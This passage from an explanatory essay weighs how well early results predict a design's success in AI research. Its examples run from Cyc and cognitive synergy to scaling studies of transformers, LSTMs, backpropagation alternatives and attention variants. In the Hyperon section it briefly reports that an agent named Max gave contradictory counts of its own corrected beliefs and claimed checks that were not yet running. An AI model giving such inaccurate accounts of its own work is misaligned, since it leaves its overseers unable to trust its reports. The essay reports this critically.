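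By 1994 Cyc had only about a million assertions, and the crossover had not happened. In 2016, after 31 years of work, Lenat declared it ready for commercial use (MIT Technology Review, *An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work*, 2016), but the promised breakthrough never came. Yuxi Liu's history of the project, which Tsai (2025) quotes in *Obituary for Cyc*, puts the final size at about 30 million assertions, the labour at 2,000 person-years and the cost at $200 million. That is about $7 per assertion. The obituary *Douglas B. Lenat* gives a similar amount of labour but counts more than 25 million rules.

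In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules, and perhaps twice as many. By 1989 his forecast implied about 50 million entries. Cyc far exceeded the first figure but apparently never reached the second, so his defenders could say that it never reached the threshold. That claim is hard to test if the threshold can keep changing, especially since Cyc had no scores on public benchmarks to show whether its abilities were improving as it grew.

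A simpler explanation is that Cyc lacked a good way to learn. Lenat and Feigenbaum had proposed that intelligence needed no sophisticated new reasoning methods because knowledge was the only bottleneck. Cyc was the largest test of that idea, and its failure is evidence against the idea.

Language models provide further evidence, because they learned from text without a hand-built store of common sense. Writers constantly rely on facts such as "you have to be awake to eat," even if, as Lenat argued, these facts are too obvious for anyone to publish. If people in thousands of stories wake up before they have breakfast, a model that learns this pattern can predict the stories better. Understanding language does take an enormous amount of knowledge, as Lenat believed, but people did not have to enter it first.

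Opinions of Cyc still differ. Pedro Domingos called it AI's "most notorious failure", according to *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016), while Wolfram called it "a magnificent experiment" in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023). Marcus argues in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023* that researchers still need to get machines to represent and reason about common sense, even if they don't use Cyc. This is a reasonable defence of Lenat's goal, but not of entering the knowledge by hand.

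### The first-step fallacy

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel thought AI researchers were too quick to treat early success as a sign that they were close to their goal. He called this the first-step fallacy. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI, took up the argument and compared the mistake to climbing a hill and expecting to reach the sky eventually because each step takes you higher.

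Early success is good evidence that a goal is near only if the remaining problems are like the ones already solved. SHRDLU's success with a few blocks was little evidence that its design would work for general conversation, where there are far more possibilities and no complete record of the facts. Cyc's staff got better at entering knowledge, but that did not make Cyc good at learning on its own.

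Early success is some evidence that a design will lead to AGI, and it is stronger evidence when designs that will eventually fail rarely achieve it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 out of 100 designs would lead to AGI and that all ten give a good demonstration. If 72 of the other 90 do so too, a good demonstration raises a design's chance from 10% to only about 12%. If all ten good designs pass a harder test but only 18 of the others do, passing it raises the chance to about 36%.

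Language models have passed harder tests than SHRDLU did. SHRDLU was a single demonstration in a small world, whereas language models kept improving as their developers enlarged them. Anyone who expected them to stall because earlier designs did would have been badly wrong.

Bar-Hillel's warning still holds despite this, because it is about what early success can prove and does not imply that every promising design will stall. Dreyfus went further in 2012, writing that there was no reason to think researchers were making progress towards AI at all. That claim is much harder to defend now that one kind of system can write software, hold a conversation and learn unfamiliar games.

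Whether language models will reach AGI depends on whether their remaining weaknesses resemble the ones developers have already fixed. Long-term memory may be a different kind of problem, since it did not improve along with GPT-5's other abilities. But playing unfamiliar games also seemed like a different kind of problem until models learned to do it.

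## Systems whose parts work alone but not together

Early success is weak evidence that a design will reach AGI, and some researchers argue that early failure is weak evidence that it won't. They think general intelligence needs several components that make one another more effective, so a good design might perform badly until nearly all of them are in place. If so, researchers may be giving up on good designs too soon. But people could also use this argument to defend a bad design for decades.

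### How components could help one another

Cognitive synergy is the hypothesis that general intelligence depends on several components helping one another, so that a partial set performs badly. Under this hypothesis, a mind has different kinds of memory, such as those for facts, skills and past experiences, and a different way of learning for each. Any one of these learning processes would run into a combinatorial explosion by itself, but the others can help it avoid one.

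Goertzel (2018), in *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, calls a process stuck when it finds no step likely to bring the system much closer to its goals. Two processes have synergy if there are many situations in which exactly one of them is stuck. Suppose logical reasoning and evolutionary search each get stuck 30% of the time. If they always get stuck together, having both doesn't help. If they get stuck independently, both are stuck only 9% of the time, and if they never get stuck together, at least one can always continue.

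The second process must also be able to use the first one's partial results. In Goertzel's example, a system has the fact that Bob is nice and must infer whether he is helpful. With invented numbers, reasoning might take 100 steps, while switching to evolutionary search might take 50: 10 to translate the problem, 30 to solve it and 10 to translate the answer back. Goertzel conjectures that the best partners are similar enough that translation takes few steps, but different enough that they get stuck in different places.

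This kind of help doesn't fully explain why a partial system would be almost useless. If two processes never get stuck at the same time, removing one leaves the system stuck on 30% of steps. It would almost never finish a task that takes 20 consecutive steps (0.7^20 is about 0.08%), but it would still do fairly well on short tasks, so its builders could see progress.

### Why partial systems might lose to simpler programs

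Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) give a stronger version of the hypothesis in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* They imagine a design with ten critical components. With all ten it has human-level general intelligence, with eight it is badly impaired, and with six it can hardly do anything. They admit this is a simplification, since nobody has a list of ten such components, and suspect many different combinations could work.

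A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose a system has ten components, each working at 80% of its full level, and its performance is the product of the ten. The system performs at 11% of its full level (0.8^10). Perfecting one component raises this to 13%, while raising all ten to 90% brings it to 35%, and raising all ten to 99% brings it to 90%. A team could work on one component for years and see almost no improvement in the whole system. This is only an illustration, because nobody has shown that the parts of a mind combine by multiplication.

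Goertzel and Wigmore add a second assumption and call the result "tricky cognitive synergy". They suppose that for any given task, some program is much simpler than six of the ten components and does the task much better. They reason that a component that has to cooperate with many others is harder to build than one that works alone, which matches their experience with OpenCog.

One of Goertzel and Wigmore's examples is the coffee test, in which a machine must enter an ordinary American house and work out how to make coffee. A robot designed specially for kitchens might pass, while a general mind that was two-thirds complete might fail. Any test of partial progress would then favour the wrong system. They conclude that AGI developers shouldn't worry much about a lack of impressive intermediate results, "just as 2/3 of a human brain may not be much use".

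The evolution of the brain is some evidence against this. Each of our ancestors had to survive with the brain it had, so at least one path to human intelligence worked at every stage. But those ancestors had complete, simpler minds, not human minds with parts missing. Perhaps designers should therefore start with a simple whole system and improve it, instead of building ten advanced parts and joining them at the end.

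### Loosemore's case for staying close to the human mind

Richard Loosemore, another AGI researcher, argued in the comments on Goertzel and Wigmore's post that small changes in a system's mechanisms can have large and unpredictable effects on its behaviour, even inside a single component.

Some very simple systems are like this. Take a number x between 0 and 1, replace it with r·x·(1 − x), and repeat. If r is 3.5, the results normally settle into a cycle of four values. If r is 3.6, they normally jump around without ever repeating.

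Loosemore worries that a designer with a poor system may be unable to reach a slightly better one by adjusting it, because the better one has completely different mechanisms. He expects such traps to be common. Evolution avoided them by trial and error, so he suggests keeping designs as close as possible to the human mind, with cognitive psychology as the guide.

Goertzel agreed that the components are tricky internally too, but thought researchers could find workable designs by careful analysis and then tune them by hand and automatically. Loosemore replied that the tuning would get stuck.

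Loosemore's advice assumes that a model based on psychology resembles the brain in the ways that matter, which is doubtful because very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour in an experiment. Language models also weaken his case, since nobody based the transformer closely on human psychology, yet developers have improved it for years by adjusting and enlarging it. Other designs may still get stuck, but staying close to the human mind is evidently not the only way to avoid that.

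### Soar and ACT-R

In 2010 John Laird, who led the development of Soar, and Robert Wray listed twelve requirements for a general cognitive architecture, such as using large bodies of diverse knowledge and learning continually. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes their warning that a design that meets some of these requirements can't necessarily be extended to meet the others without losing the ones it already meets.

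A program might reason quickly because its facts never change. If its developers then make it learn continually, it may have to recheck old conclusions whenever a fact changes, which may slow it down. IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but Adams and colleagues point out that using the same technology for insurance would take significant reprogramming.

Laird and Wray's warning means that success with some parts of a system is weak evidence that the whole will work. Goertzel and Wigmore's argument means that failure with some parts is also weak evidence about the whole, so if both are right, experiments on partial systems can't tell us much either way.

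Soar uses if-then rules. When its rules do not determine what to do next, the program creates a smaller goal of resolving the difficulty, then saves the result as a new rule. Its best-known success came in 1997, when Soar programs flew simulated American military aircraft in a large training exercise, using thousands of rules that developers had written.

ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson developed, has been more successful as a theory of how people think than as a step towards AGI. Researchers use it to predict how long people take to do a task and what mistakes they make, and its account of how people learn skills led to software that teaches algebra. In 2017 Laird, Christian Lebiere of the ACT-R project and Paul Rosenbloom, one of Soar's creators, proposed a "standard model of the mind" based on what their designs had in common.

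These researchers came to agree on many of the parts of a human-like mind, but neither Soar nor ACT-R became an AGI. A missing critical component could explain this. However, both systems also relied heavily on people to write down knowledge for each new task, which had limited expert systems and Cyc too. That explains the result at least as well, and it doesn't require a sudden jump in ability when the last component is added.

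### OpenCog and Hyperon

OpenCog is the clearest attempt to build a system on cognitive synergy. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes its history. In the late 1990s, Goertzel's Webmind project tried to run many pattern-finding programs across the internet, but the technology of the time was inadequate. Its successor, Novamente, kept all its knowledge in one store, the Atomspace, where different processes such as logical reasoning and evolutionary learning could work on it.

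The Atomspace is a network in which a link can connect several items or other links. It can record that Anna believes the shop is shut by linking "shop" to "shut" and then linking "Anna" to that link. Because every process reads and writes the same network, one process can in theory continue where another gets stuck.

Novamente led to research papers and a few practical uses, mainly in language processing and signal analysis. In 2008 its developers released much of it as open-source software under the name OpenCog. Outside programmers added to OpenCog, but it was hard to use and to run at large scale. When two developers connected it to Torch, a software library for neural networks, the combination was inefficient because OpenCog was much slower than the neural networks.

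In an integration bottleneck, joining the components limits progress more than building them does. Speed differences are one form of this problem. If a neural network takes 1 millisecond per step, a reasoning program takes 100, and each has to wait for the other, a full step takes 101 milliseconds. Making the network ten times faster then saves less than 1% of the time. The number of possible connections also grows faster than the number of components, from 45 pairs among 10 components to 190 among 20.

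Around 2020 the developers decided to rebuild OpenCog almost from scratch as Hyperon, with a new Atomspace and a new programming language, MeTTa. They mainly wanted a faster and more usable system, but also to build the mathematics of cognitive synergy into it. The rebuild is evidence that the old software had failed to scale, but it provides little evidence about cognitive synergy because OpenCog never ran well enough to test the idea.

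The ASI Alliance, which Goertzel heads, quotes him as claiming that Hyperon now has "extremely fast and scalable versions" of the Atomspace and MeTTa, though he says there is still work to do. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel describes OmegaClaw as the first Hyperon system that ordinary people can easily talk to. The agent uses ordinary language models for conversation and adds a thin layer of Hyperon memory and reasoning. Its control loop is only about 200 lines of MeTTa, according to the developer guide *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw*.

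Goertzel's main evidence for OmegaClaw is a conversation with an agent called Max. He gave Max a mathematical paper on honesty that he had written with help from language models. Max objected that a mind divided into compartments may not notice contradictions between them, and cited an earlier check of its own beliefs. Goertzel agreed and revised the paper. He writes that Max then modified itself accordingly.

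The conversation was impressive, but it is weak evidence for Hyperon. In one message Max wrote that five of its seven beliefs about itself had been inflated and that only an outside challenge had caught them, but in another it wrote that the challenge had caught two. When Goertzel asked days later about changes to its code, Max said it had built the new checks but they were not yet running in its continuous loop. Language models can produce similar discussions by themselves, so one would have to run the same models without the Hyperon layer to know what it adds. Goertzel offers only his impression that OmegaClaw agents feel different from ordinary chatbots, and he says that Max is not a human-level AGI.

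### How much a lack of results should count

A project can use Goertzel and Wigmore's argument to discount poor intermediate results, and Bayes' rule shows by how much. Suppose 100 of 1,000 AGI projects have workable designs, and 5% of the 900 unworkable projects, or 45, show good intermediate results anyway. The other 855 show none.

If partial systems usually perform badly, perhaps only 10 of 100 workable projects show good results early on. The other 90 show none, and neither do 855 unworkable projects, so a project without early results still has a 9.5% chance of being workable (90 out of 945), slightly less than the original 10%. If 80 of the workable projects showed early results, only 20 would show none, and the chance would fall to 2.3% (20 out of 875).

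| Share of workable projects that show early results | Chance that a project is workable if it shows none | Chance if it shows some |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5% | 18% |
| 80% | 2.3% | 64% |

The last column shows the drawback of this protection. Builders who claim that their project's failures mean little must also give less weight to its early successes. The argument also doesn't help identify a good design, since the builders of any unfinished system with many parts can use it.

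The estimate also depends on how likely it is that partial systems perform badly. Someone who thinks the two rows are equally plausible should lower the chance of success to about 6% after seeing no results, which is a real drop but doesn't make failure certain.

Goertzel has since moved towards the view in the second row. In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, published soon after the AGI-26 conference in July 2026, he expects a good new component to improve many measured scores, even if it makes a few worse and its full benefit comes later. He still expects occasional jumps when several components suddenly work well together. He plans to add one mechanism at a time, test and tune the system, and keep only what helps.

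Researchers could measure synergy by testing mechanisms separately and together. Suppose a system scores 40 points without two new mechanisms, 45 with better memory, 44 with better reasoning and 60 with both. The separate gains add up to 9 points, but the joint gain is 20, so 11 points come from the combination. Testing every combination of ten mechanisms would take 1,024 versions of the system, so researchers would have to choose which combinations to try.

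Goertzel admits that his team still lacks the tests it needs and that Hyperon's mechanisms may fail to work together. He also warns that a component that works in a small trial usually needs a lot of adjustment to work at scale, and that adjusting dozens of components at once would be intractable. By his newer standard, a continued lack of measured gains would count against Hyperon much more than it would have under the 2011 argument.

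### Language models as a counterexample

Language models have shown partial progress for years, even while lacking an important ability. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory on Hendrycks and colleagues' test of ten abilities, yet it was useful for many kinds of work. If the ten abilities combined by multiplication, its total score would have been zero.

How these models are trained helps explain the difference. The parts of a neural network learn together, so when one part changes, training can adjust the others to suit it. OpenCog's developers had to make separate programs work together largely by hand. Training the parts together avoids much of this integration work, but it does not guarantee general intelligence.

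The ARC-AGI-3 results fit Goertzel's view somewhat better. In the 2011 comments he proposed testing AGI systems on varied, unannounced tasks, and predicted that a system would score very poorly until it was nearly complete, then improve by a large jump. The best scores did jump within six months. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) also notes that GPT-6 Astra did much better with the harness that preserved its reasoning between requests. A better way of carrying information forward made the rest of the system much more effective, as cognitive synergy would predict. But Astra was far from useless without it, and models that scored below 1% on these games could already write software.

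Goertzel and Wigmore's supporters could reply that language models are the kind of simpler system that beats an unfinished AGI on tests. In 2023 Goertzel and colleagues wrote that human-level AGI would be out of reach for designs such as current language models "or anything centered on these". The supporters' reply is harder to defend as a single model succeeds at more kinds of task than it was when each program did only one thing well. Hyperon's own first public agent also depends on language models for its conversation.

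## Learning methods that win at small scale and lose at large scale

Researchers can also misjudge a complete design by testing it only at a small scale. Large models are expensive to train, so researchers usually compare new designs on small ones and assume the winner will stay ahead. Sometimes another design overtakes it as scale increases, and the scale at which this happens is called a crossover.

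### How two curves cross

Take two invented designs whose loss above the floor follows a power law, where C is compute:

- Design A: C^(-0.10)
- Design B: 1.5·C^(-0.15)

| Compute | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| About 3,300 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

At C = 1, A's error is a third lower than B's. The curves meet where C^0.05 = 1.5, which gives C = 1.5^20, or about 3,300. Beyond that point, B has the lower error.

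Someone who stopped testing at C = 100 would choose A. A's lead has already shrunk from 33% to 16% by then, which is a warning, but it is hard to predict from such a trend where the curves will cross. Halving the difference between the exponents, from 0.05 to 0.025, would move the crossover to C = 1.5^40, or about 11 million, which is more than 3,000 times higher.

We can also compare the designs by how much compute they need to reach the same loss. B needs only about 150,000 to match A's loss at C = 1,000,000, so it is 6.7 times as efficient. At C = 1,000,000,000, it is 67 times as efficient, so we can't give a single number for B's advantage without stating the scale.

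### Ten designs at several sizes

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, looked for such differences in real networks. They trained over 100 models of ten designs, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly connection strengths). They trained each model first on a large collection of English web text, then on 17 language tasks, including SuperGLUE, a set of difficult reading and reasoning tests.

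These are the SuperGLUE scores for four of the designs:

| Size | Standard Transformer | Evolved Transformer | Performer | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 56.9 | 57.1 | 48.8 | – |
| Small | 65.3 | 66.2 | 51.1 | 62.0 |
| Base | 74.0 | 70.5 | 53.4 | 57.2 |
| Large | 78.3 | 77.1 | 52.4 | 54.1 |
| XL | 81.5 | 78.3 | – | – |

The Evolved Transformer came from an automated search for better designs and combines attention with convolutions. It performed slightly better than the standard Transformer at the two smallest sizes and worse at the three largest. This may be because convolutions have a built-in assumption that nearby words are the ones that matter, which could help a small network that can't learn much on its own but restrict a larger one.

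The evidence for the Evolved Transformer's lead at small scale is weak, however. The small version beat the standard Transformer on one set of tasks but did worse on the other two, even though it had 79 million parameters and the standard model had 60 million. Its deficit at large scale is clearer, because at XL size it did worse on all three sets.

Performer replaces attention, the step in which a Transformer compares words with one another, with an approximation that takes less compute. It did worse than the standard Transformer at every size, so it never had an early lead, but it also improved little as it grew. Between the base and large sizes, its error in predicting text fell by only 2.7%, against 8.4% for the standard Transformer, and its SuperGLUE score went down.

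ALBERT got worse on the tasks as it grew, with its SuperGLUE score falling from 62.0 to 54.1. It saves memory by using the same parameters in every layer, so the large version did about nine times as much calculation as the small one but had only 34 million parameters, compared with 15 million. That leaves little room to store what it learns, which could explain why its text predictions improved so slowly, but it does not explain the drop in score. Tay and colleagues point out that their version also shared parameters between the part that reads the input and the part that writes the output, which may account for some of the trouble.

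Another weakness of the study is that the researchers trained all the designs on the same schedule. They did this to keep the comparison fair, but it would hurt a design that needs different settings. They also warn that they chose a poor way to enlarge the biggest Switch Transformer, a design that uses only some of its parameters for each word, so its weak score is not good evidence against the design.

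Overall, the standard Transformer improved fastest with compute, though it was not always the best at a given size. Versions with modest changes usually improved almost as fast, but designs that changed or replaced attention tended to improve more slowly.

The study also found that two designs can predict text equally well and still differ greatly in what they can do. Three of the models reached a loss of 1.61:

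- The large standard Transformer scored 78.3 on SuperGLUE.
- The XL Funnel Transformer, which shortens the text as it passes through the layers, scored 68.0.
- The XL MLP-Mixer, which replaces attention in the part that reads the input with a simpler way of mixing words, scored 58.9.

Many SuperGLUE tasks require a model to compare two passages, and Tay and colleagues think convolutional designs are poorly suited to this. A researcher who compared models only by their loss would miss such a weakness.

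### LSTMs and Transformers

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared two main designs, the Transformer and the older LSTM, which reads a sequence one step at a time. They trained networks of about 1.6 to 29 million parameters on the same web text. They tuned each design separately, trying eight learning rates (the size of the adjustments during training) at each of 11 network sizes.

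They then took the lowest loss each design reached for a given amount of compute, subtracted a floor of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the rest. The exponent was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers. From these curves they calculated how many times more compute an LSTM needs to match a Transformer:

| Point of comparison | Extra compute an LSTM needs |
|---|---|
| Loss of 3.4 above the floor | 7.9 times |
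| Loss of 2.5 above the floor | 29 times |
| Typical training compute in 2017 | About 77 times (extrapolated) |

The Transformer was ahead throughout the experiments and its lead grew, so no crossover was observed. If we extend the fitted curves to smaller amounts of compute, they meet at around 10^13 FLOP, about a thousandth of the smallest amount used in the fit. A researcher would have had to use extremely small networks to find the LSTM ahead.

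The likely cause is a memory bottleneck. An LSTM has to fit everything it has read into a fixed set of numbers, however long the text is, while a Transformer can look back at each earlier word. A larger network can use more detail from the text, so losing that detail probably harms its performance more. The experiments did not test this explanation, and they used short passages of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words). LSTM training also carried corrections back only 32 tokens at a time, following earlier practice, which may have contributed to the gap.

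The figures for larger scales are much less certain. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the improvements they considered made training 3,360 times more efficient at 2023 levels of compute, mostly because of the move from LSTMs to Transformers. But this estimate extends the curves to roughly 100,000 times more compute than the experiments used. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. They also acknowledge that LSTMs might scale better with better settings, since people have spent far more effort tuning Transformers.

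If they are right, estimates of yearly progress in algorithms depend on the design used for comparison. Suppose companies train ever larger Transformers of one design, each twice as efficient as a plain Transformer. Their efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays constant at two times when measured against plain Transformers.

### Improvements that do not depend on scale

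Gundlach and colleagues also built a "Retro Transformer" that undid four later improvements. Those improvements had changed how units respond to their input, how the network keeps its internal numbers in a manageable range, how it represents word order, and how the learning rate varies during training. The retro version's scaling exponent was 0.089, almost the same as the modern version's 0.093.

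An improvement of this kind lowers the curve without changing its slope. If it makes every calculation twice as useful, the loss above the floor changes from A·C^(-a) to A·(2C)^(-a), so the network needs half the compute to reach the same loss at any scale. Most of the four changes make training smoother or more efficient, which helps a small network as much as a large one. Unlike the move from LSTMs to Transformers, they do not change which parts of the text the network can use.

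The combined gain is also smaller than the separate gains imply. Multiplying them together predicts that a modern Transformer is 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM at the smallest scale, but the measured figure was 7.9 times. Two improvements may fix the same problem, so the second adds less once the first is in place.

Some improvements depend on scale but don't change the design. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for dividing compute between a larger network and more data. It implied that with 1,000 times as much compute, the network should be about 155 times larger but the data only 6.5 times larger. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that both should grow about equally, which in this example means roughly 32-fold each.

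The two rules give similar results over the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested, but differ beyond it. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the later rule was 3.7 times as efficient at 2023 levels. Later researchers traced the earlier rule's error partly to the small size of Kaplan and colleagues' experiments and to how they counted parameters.

### Alternatives to backpropagation

Nearly all large neural networks learn by backpropagation. The training program measures the error at the output and passes it back one layer at a time to work out how much each connection contributed. If a connection multiplies the signal going forward by 0.8, it also multiplies the error going back by 0.8. The brain has no known way to do this, because its connections carry signals in one direction and a separate return path would have to match their strengths.

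Researchers have therefore looked for methods that a brain could use:

- **Feedback alignment** sends the error back through fixed random connections. This can work because the forward connections gradually adjust to suit the random ones.
- **Direct feedback alignment** sends the error from the output straight to every layer through fixed random connections, so all the layers can learn at the same time.
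- **Target propagation** gives each layer a target to aim for. It finds the target by working backwards from the right answer, using connections that have learned to reverse each layer.

Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, tested alternatives to backpropagation, including feedback alignment and target propagation, on three sets of images. Several versions nearly matched backpropagation on MNIST, a set of small handwritten digits. The gap was larger on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. On ImageNet, with larger photographs in 1,000 categories, backpropagation got 28.6% right, feedback alignment 6.9% and target propagation less than 2%. Backpropagation itself did poorly because the researchers left out a feature of ordinary convolutional networks that a brain could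 not copy.

An attempt to test direct feedback alignment on ImageNet failed because the network ran out of memory on a 16-gigabyte chip. The method needs a connection from every output to every unit. The network had 1,000 outputs, one for each category, and about 150,000 units in its first layer, so that layer alone needed about 150 million feedback connections.

Target propagation is limited instead by how little information a label contains. Every picture of a cat has the label "cat", so the last hidden layer's target starts from the same point for all of them, even though the pictures differ. When Bartunov and colleagues added 512 extra outputs that carried more detail about each picture, a version of the method improved a lot on CIFAR-10. They did not rule out that better tuning would help on ImageNet too.

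Other researchers were more hopeful about direct feedback alignment. *Principled Training of Neural Networks with Direct Feedback Alignment* (Launay, Poli and Krzakala, 2019) suggested that narrow layers prevent the forward connections from adjusting to the random ones. *Direct Feedback Alignment Scales to Modern Deep Learning Tasks and Architectures* (Launay and others, 2020) reported results close to backpropagation's for a range of modern networks, though with a larger gap for Transformers.

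In *Scaling Laws Beyond Backpropagation* (2022), Filipovich, Cappelli, Launay and colleagues measured how that gap changes with model size. They trained language models of 57 to 509 million parameters with both methods. Direct feedback alignment saves about 30% of the compute by skipping much of the backward calculation, so it could have outperformed backpropagation on the same compute budget despite learning less from each example.

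Filipovich and colleagues found that backpropagation outperformed direct feedback alignment at every scale they tested, and that its lead grew with scale. The scaling exponent was 0.071 with backpropagation and 0.040 with direct feedback alignment, so a tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by about 15% and 9% respectively. Both results held even when the researchers assumed that special hardware let the rest of direct feedback alignment's learning step use no compute.

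In *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026) attribute direct feedback alignment's poor scaling to its fixed feedback connections, which always treat the error in the same way. A unit's effect on the output depends on what the layers after it are doing, and this dependence gets more complicated as a network gets deeper. The researchers gave each point that receives feedback a small network that learns to predict the final answer, and used that network to calculate the feedback for each example.

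On ImageNet, the new method raised a small image Transformer's accuracy to 66.3%, from 0.7% with plain direct feedback alignment, compared with 73.6% for backpropagation. However, Lin and colleagues divided the network into only three blocks for this test and used ordinary backpropagation inside each one. The method still loses accuracy as it relies less on backpropagation. When they divided another network into 16 blocks instead of four, its accuracy on a set of small photographs dropped from 55.4% to 50.5%, compared with 68.0% for backpropagation.

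A survey by Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, collects the best results for many other methods. Weight Mirror, which learns feedback connections that match the forward ones, comes within half a percentage point of backpropagation on ImageNet. Forward-Forward, which sends no error backwards and trains each layer on its own goal, reaches 26.2% accuracy, compared with 76.2% for a standard network trained by backpropagation. Al Mubasher and Awad found no method without a backward error signal that matched backpropagation on ImageNet or in a large language model.

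Exact copies of the forward connections therefore aren't necessary, but a network does seem to need a fairly accurate error signal. It is harder to say whether methods without one are bad or merely unsuited to today's chips. Those chips run large blocks of identical calculations fastest, while many brain-like methods make small, separate updates, so some of these methods might do better on different hardware. But poor use of hardware cannot explain the results of Filipovich and colleagues, because they counted calculations rather than running time.

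### Faster optimisers

An optimiser is the rule for adjusting each parameter based on the error signal. AdamW has long been the usual choice for language models, but inventors of new optimisers often claim that theirs train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) tests ten optimisers, each carefully tuned, on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters.

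The fastest methods, including Muon and Soap, adjust a whole grid of parameters together, whereas AdamW scales the adjustment of each parameter separately. They were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in the smallest models, but only 1.1 times as fast in the largest. A run that takes 14 days with AdamW would take 10 days at the first rate and almost 13 at the second. It is unclear from these results what would happen in models hundreds of times larger, but the trend is discouraging.

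Some inventors had overstated their optimisers' advantage by testing them against a badly tuned AdamW. Even after careful tuning, however, the speed-up shrank as models grew, and the cause remains unclear.

Some new optimisers still do well as models grow. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports tests on models of up to 720 million parameters. Some optimisers that use only the direction of each adjustment beat AdamW in small models when each update used many examples, but they lost this advantage in larger models. Muon also got worse as models grew, while a modified version called D-Muon performed well in every setting. AdEMAMix and MARS were well ahead of the others at the largest size, but the tests covered a narrow range of sizes, so their lead may not last in larger models either.

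A rule that needs fewer steps can take longer over each step. In the same tests, Soap slowed down the most as models grew, so it loses some of its advantage on real hardware.

The problem with SGD, a much simpler optimiser, is unstable training. When Gundlach and colleagues trained on small batches of examples, loss fell at nearly the same rate with SGD as with AdamW. But they found it almost impossible to scale up a Transformer with SGD when they used more than 128 examples per update. This matters at large scale because developers use big batches to divide the work among many chips.

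### Efficient attention

In full attention, a Transformer compares each token with every earlier one. A text of 1,000 tokens takes about 500,000 comparisons, and a text of 100,000 tokens takes about 5 billion. The text is 100 times longer but needs 10,000 times as many comparisons. Designers have tried several ways to reduce this cost:

- Sliding-window attention compares each token only with the most recent ones.
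- Sparse attention compares it with a limited selection of earlier tokens.
- Linear attention and state-space models compress the earlier text into a fixed set of numbers, called a state, and update it with each new token.

A fixed-size state greatly reduces the computation needed for long texts, but it limits memory in the same way an LSTM's state does. Hybrid models therefore keep full attention in some layers. A model that uses full attention in only 10 of its 40 layers makes a quarter of the comparisons it would make with full attention in all 40, and it can still look up an exact word from much earlier in the text.

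The Chinese company MiniMax used hybrid attention in its earlier models but returned to full attention in M2, released in October 2025. M2 has 230 billion parameters and uses 10 billion for each token, according to LMSYS's *No Free Lunch* (2025). MiniMax (2025) explained that efficient attention was not yet clearly better than full attention in a real product.

MiniMax's first reason was accuracy on hard tasks with long texts. The blogger tscholak describes how the company converted a model trained with full attention into a hybrid. The hybrid was much worse at reasoning that combined several pieces of information from distant parts of a text. The original model had developed attention patterns for finding earlier text and continuing sequences. MiniMax tried to identify these patterns and leave them unchanged, but could not find them all reliably. The test may understate what hybrids can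 do, since a model trained as a hybrid from the start might have learned other ways to do the same job.

The company also tested sliding-window attention. Raschka reports in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* that the version with full attention scored 90 and the sliding-window version scored 72 on a task that requires picking out the common words in a text of about 128,000 tokens. Full attention also led by 15 and 17.6 points on two translation tests. Sliding-window attention has a built-in assumption that recent words are enough, which limits the model when the answer depends on the whole text. A test on short texts would hardly reveal this limit.

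The remaining reasons concern hardware and software:

- **Precision.** Developers save memory by storing numbers with fewer digits. A compressed state can be sensitive to the rounding errors.
- **Caching.** Coding agents often read the same files many times. With full attention, a system can store its work on the shared text and reuse it, but some software for efficient attention lacks this feature.
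- **Drafting ahead.** In speculative decoding, a cheaper method guesses several tokens and the main model checks them together. Some kinds of efficient attention had no clear way to support this.

Raschka notes that these limits come from particular implementations, not from efficient attention in general. Engineers could fix them without changing the design, but a window that is too short will lose information on any hardware.

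Other laboratories continued with hybrids. The Weekly Kaitchup names Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, Liquid AI's LFM and IBM's Granite 4.0 as part of a trend that MiniMax had left. Their developers may have put more weight on cost. If a model mainly handles long documents or has to run on cheap hardware, a large saving can justify slightly lower accuracy.

MiniMax also kept pursuing efficient attention. VentureBeat reports that the company planned a new form of sparse attention for its next series, M3.

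## Different designs that reach the same performance

In several large comparisons, networks with quite different designs performed about equally well once they had enough data and compute. So far, researchers have shown this only for a fairly narrow group of neural networks, and it doesn't hold for LSTMs, which fall further behind Transformers as both grow. If every design performed equally well with enough data and compute, there would be many routes to AGI and the choice among them would hardly matter.

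### Designs with the same slope

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu measured how error falls as training data grows. They covered translation, text prediction, image recognition and speech recognition. For each task, they trained networks on subsets of the data, each about twice the size of the one before, and looked for the best network size for each subset.

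The error followed a power law, and different designs often had the same exponent. In word prediction, the exponent was about 0.066 for both LSTMs and recurrent highway networks, which update their memory differently. In speech recognition, it was about 0.30 for both a design with attention and one without. A better optimiser lowered the error of one text model by about 5% but barely changed the exponent.

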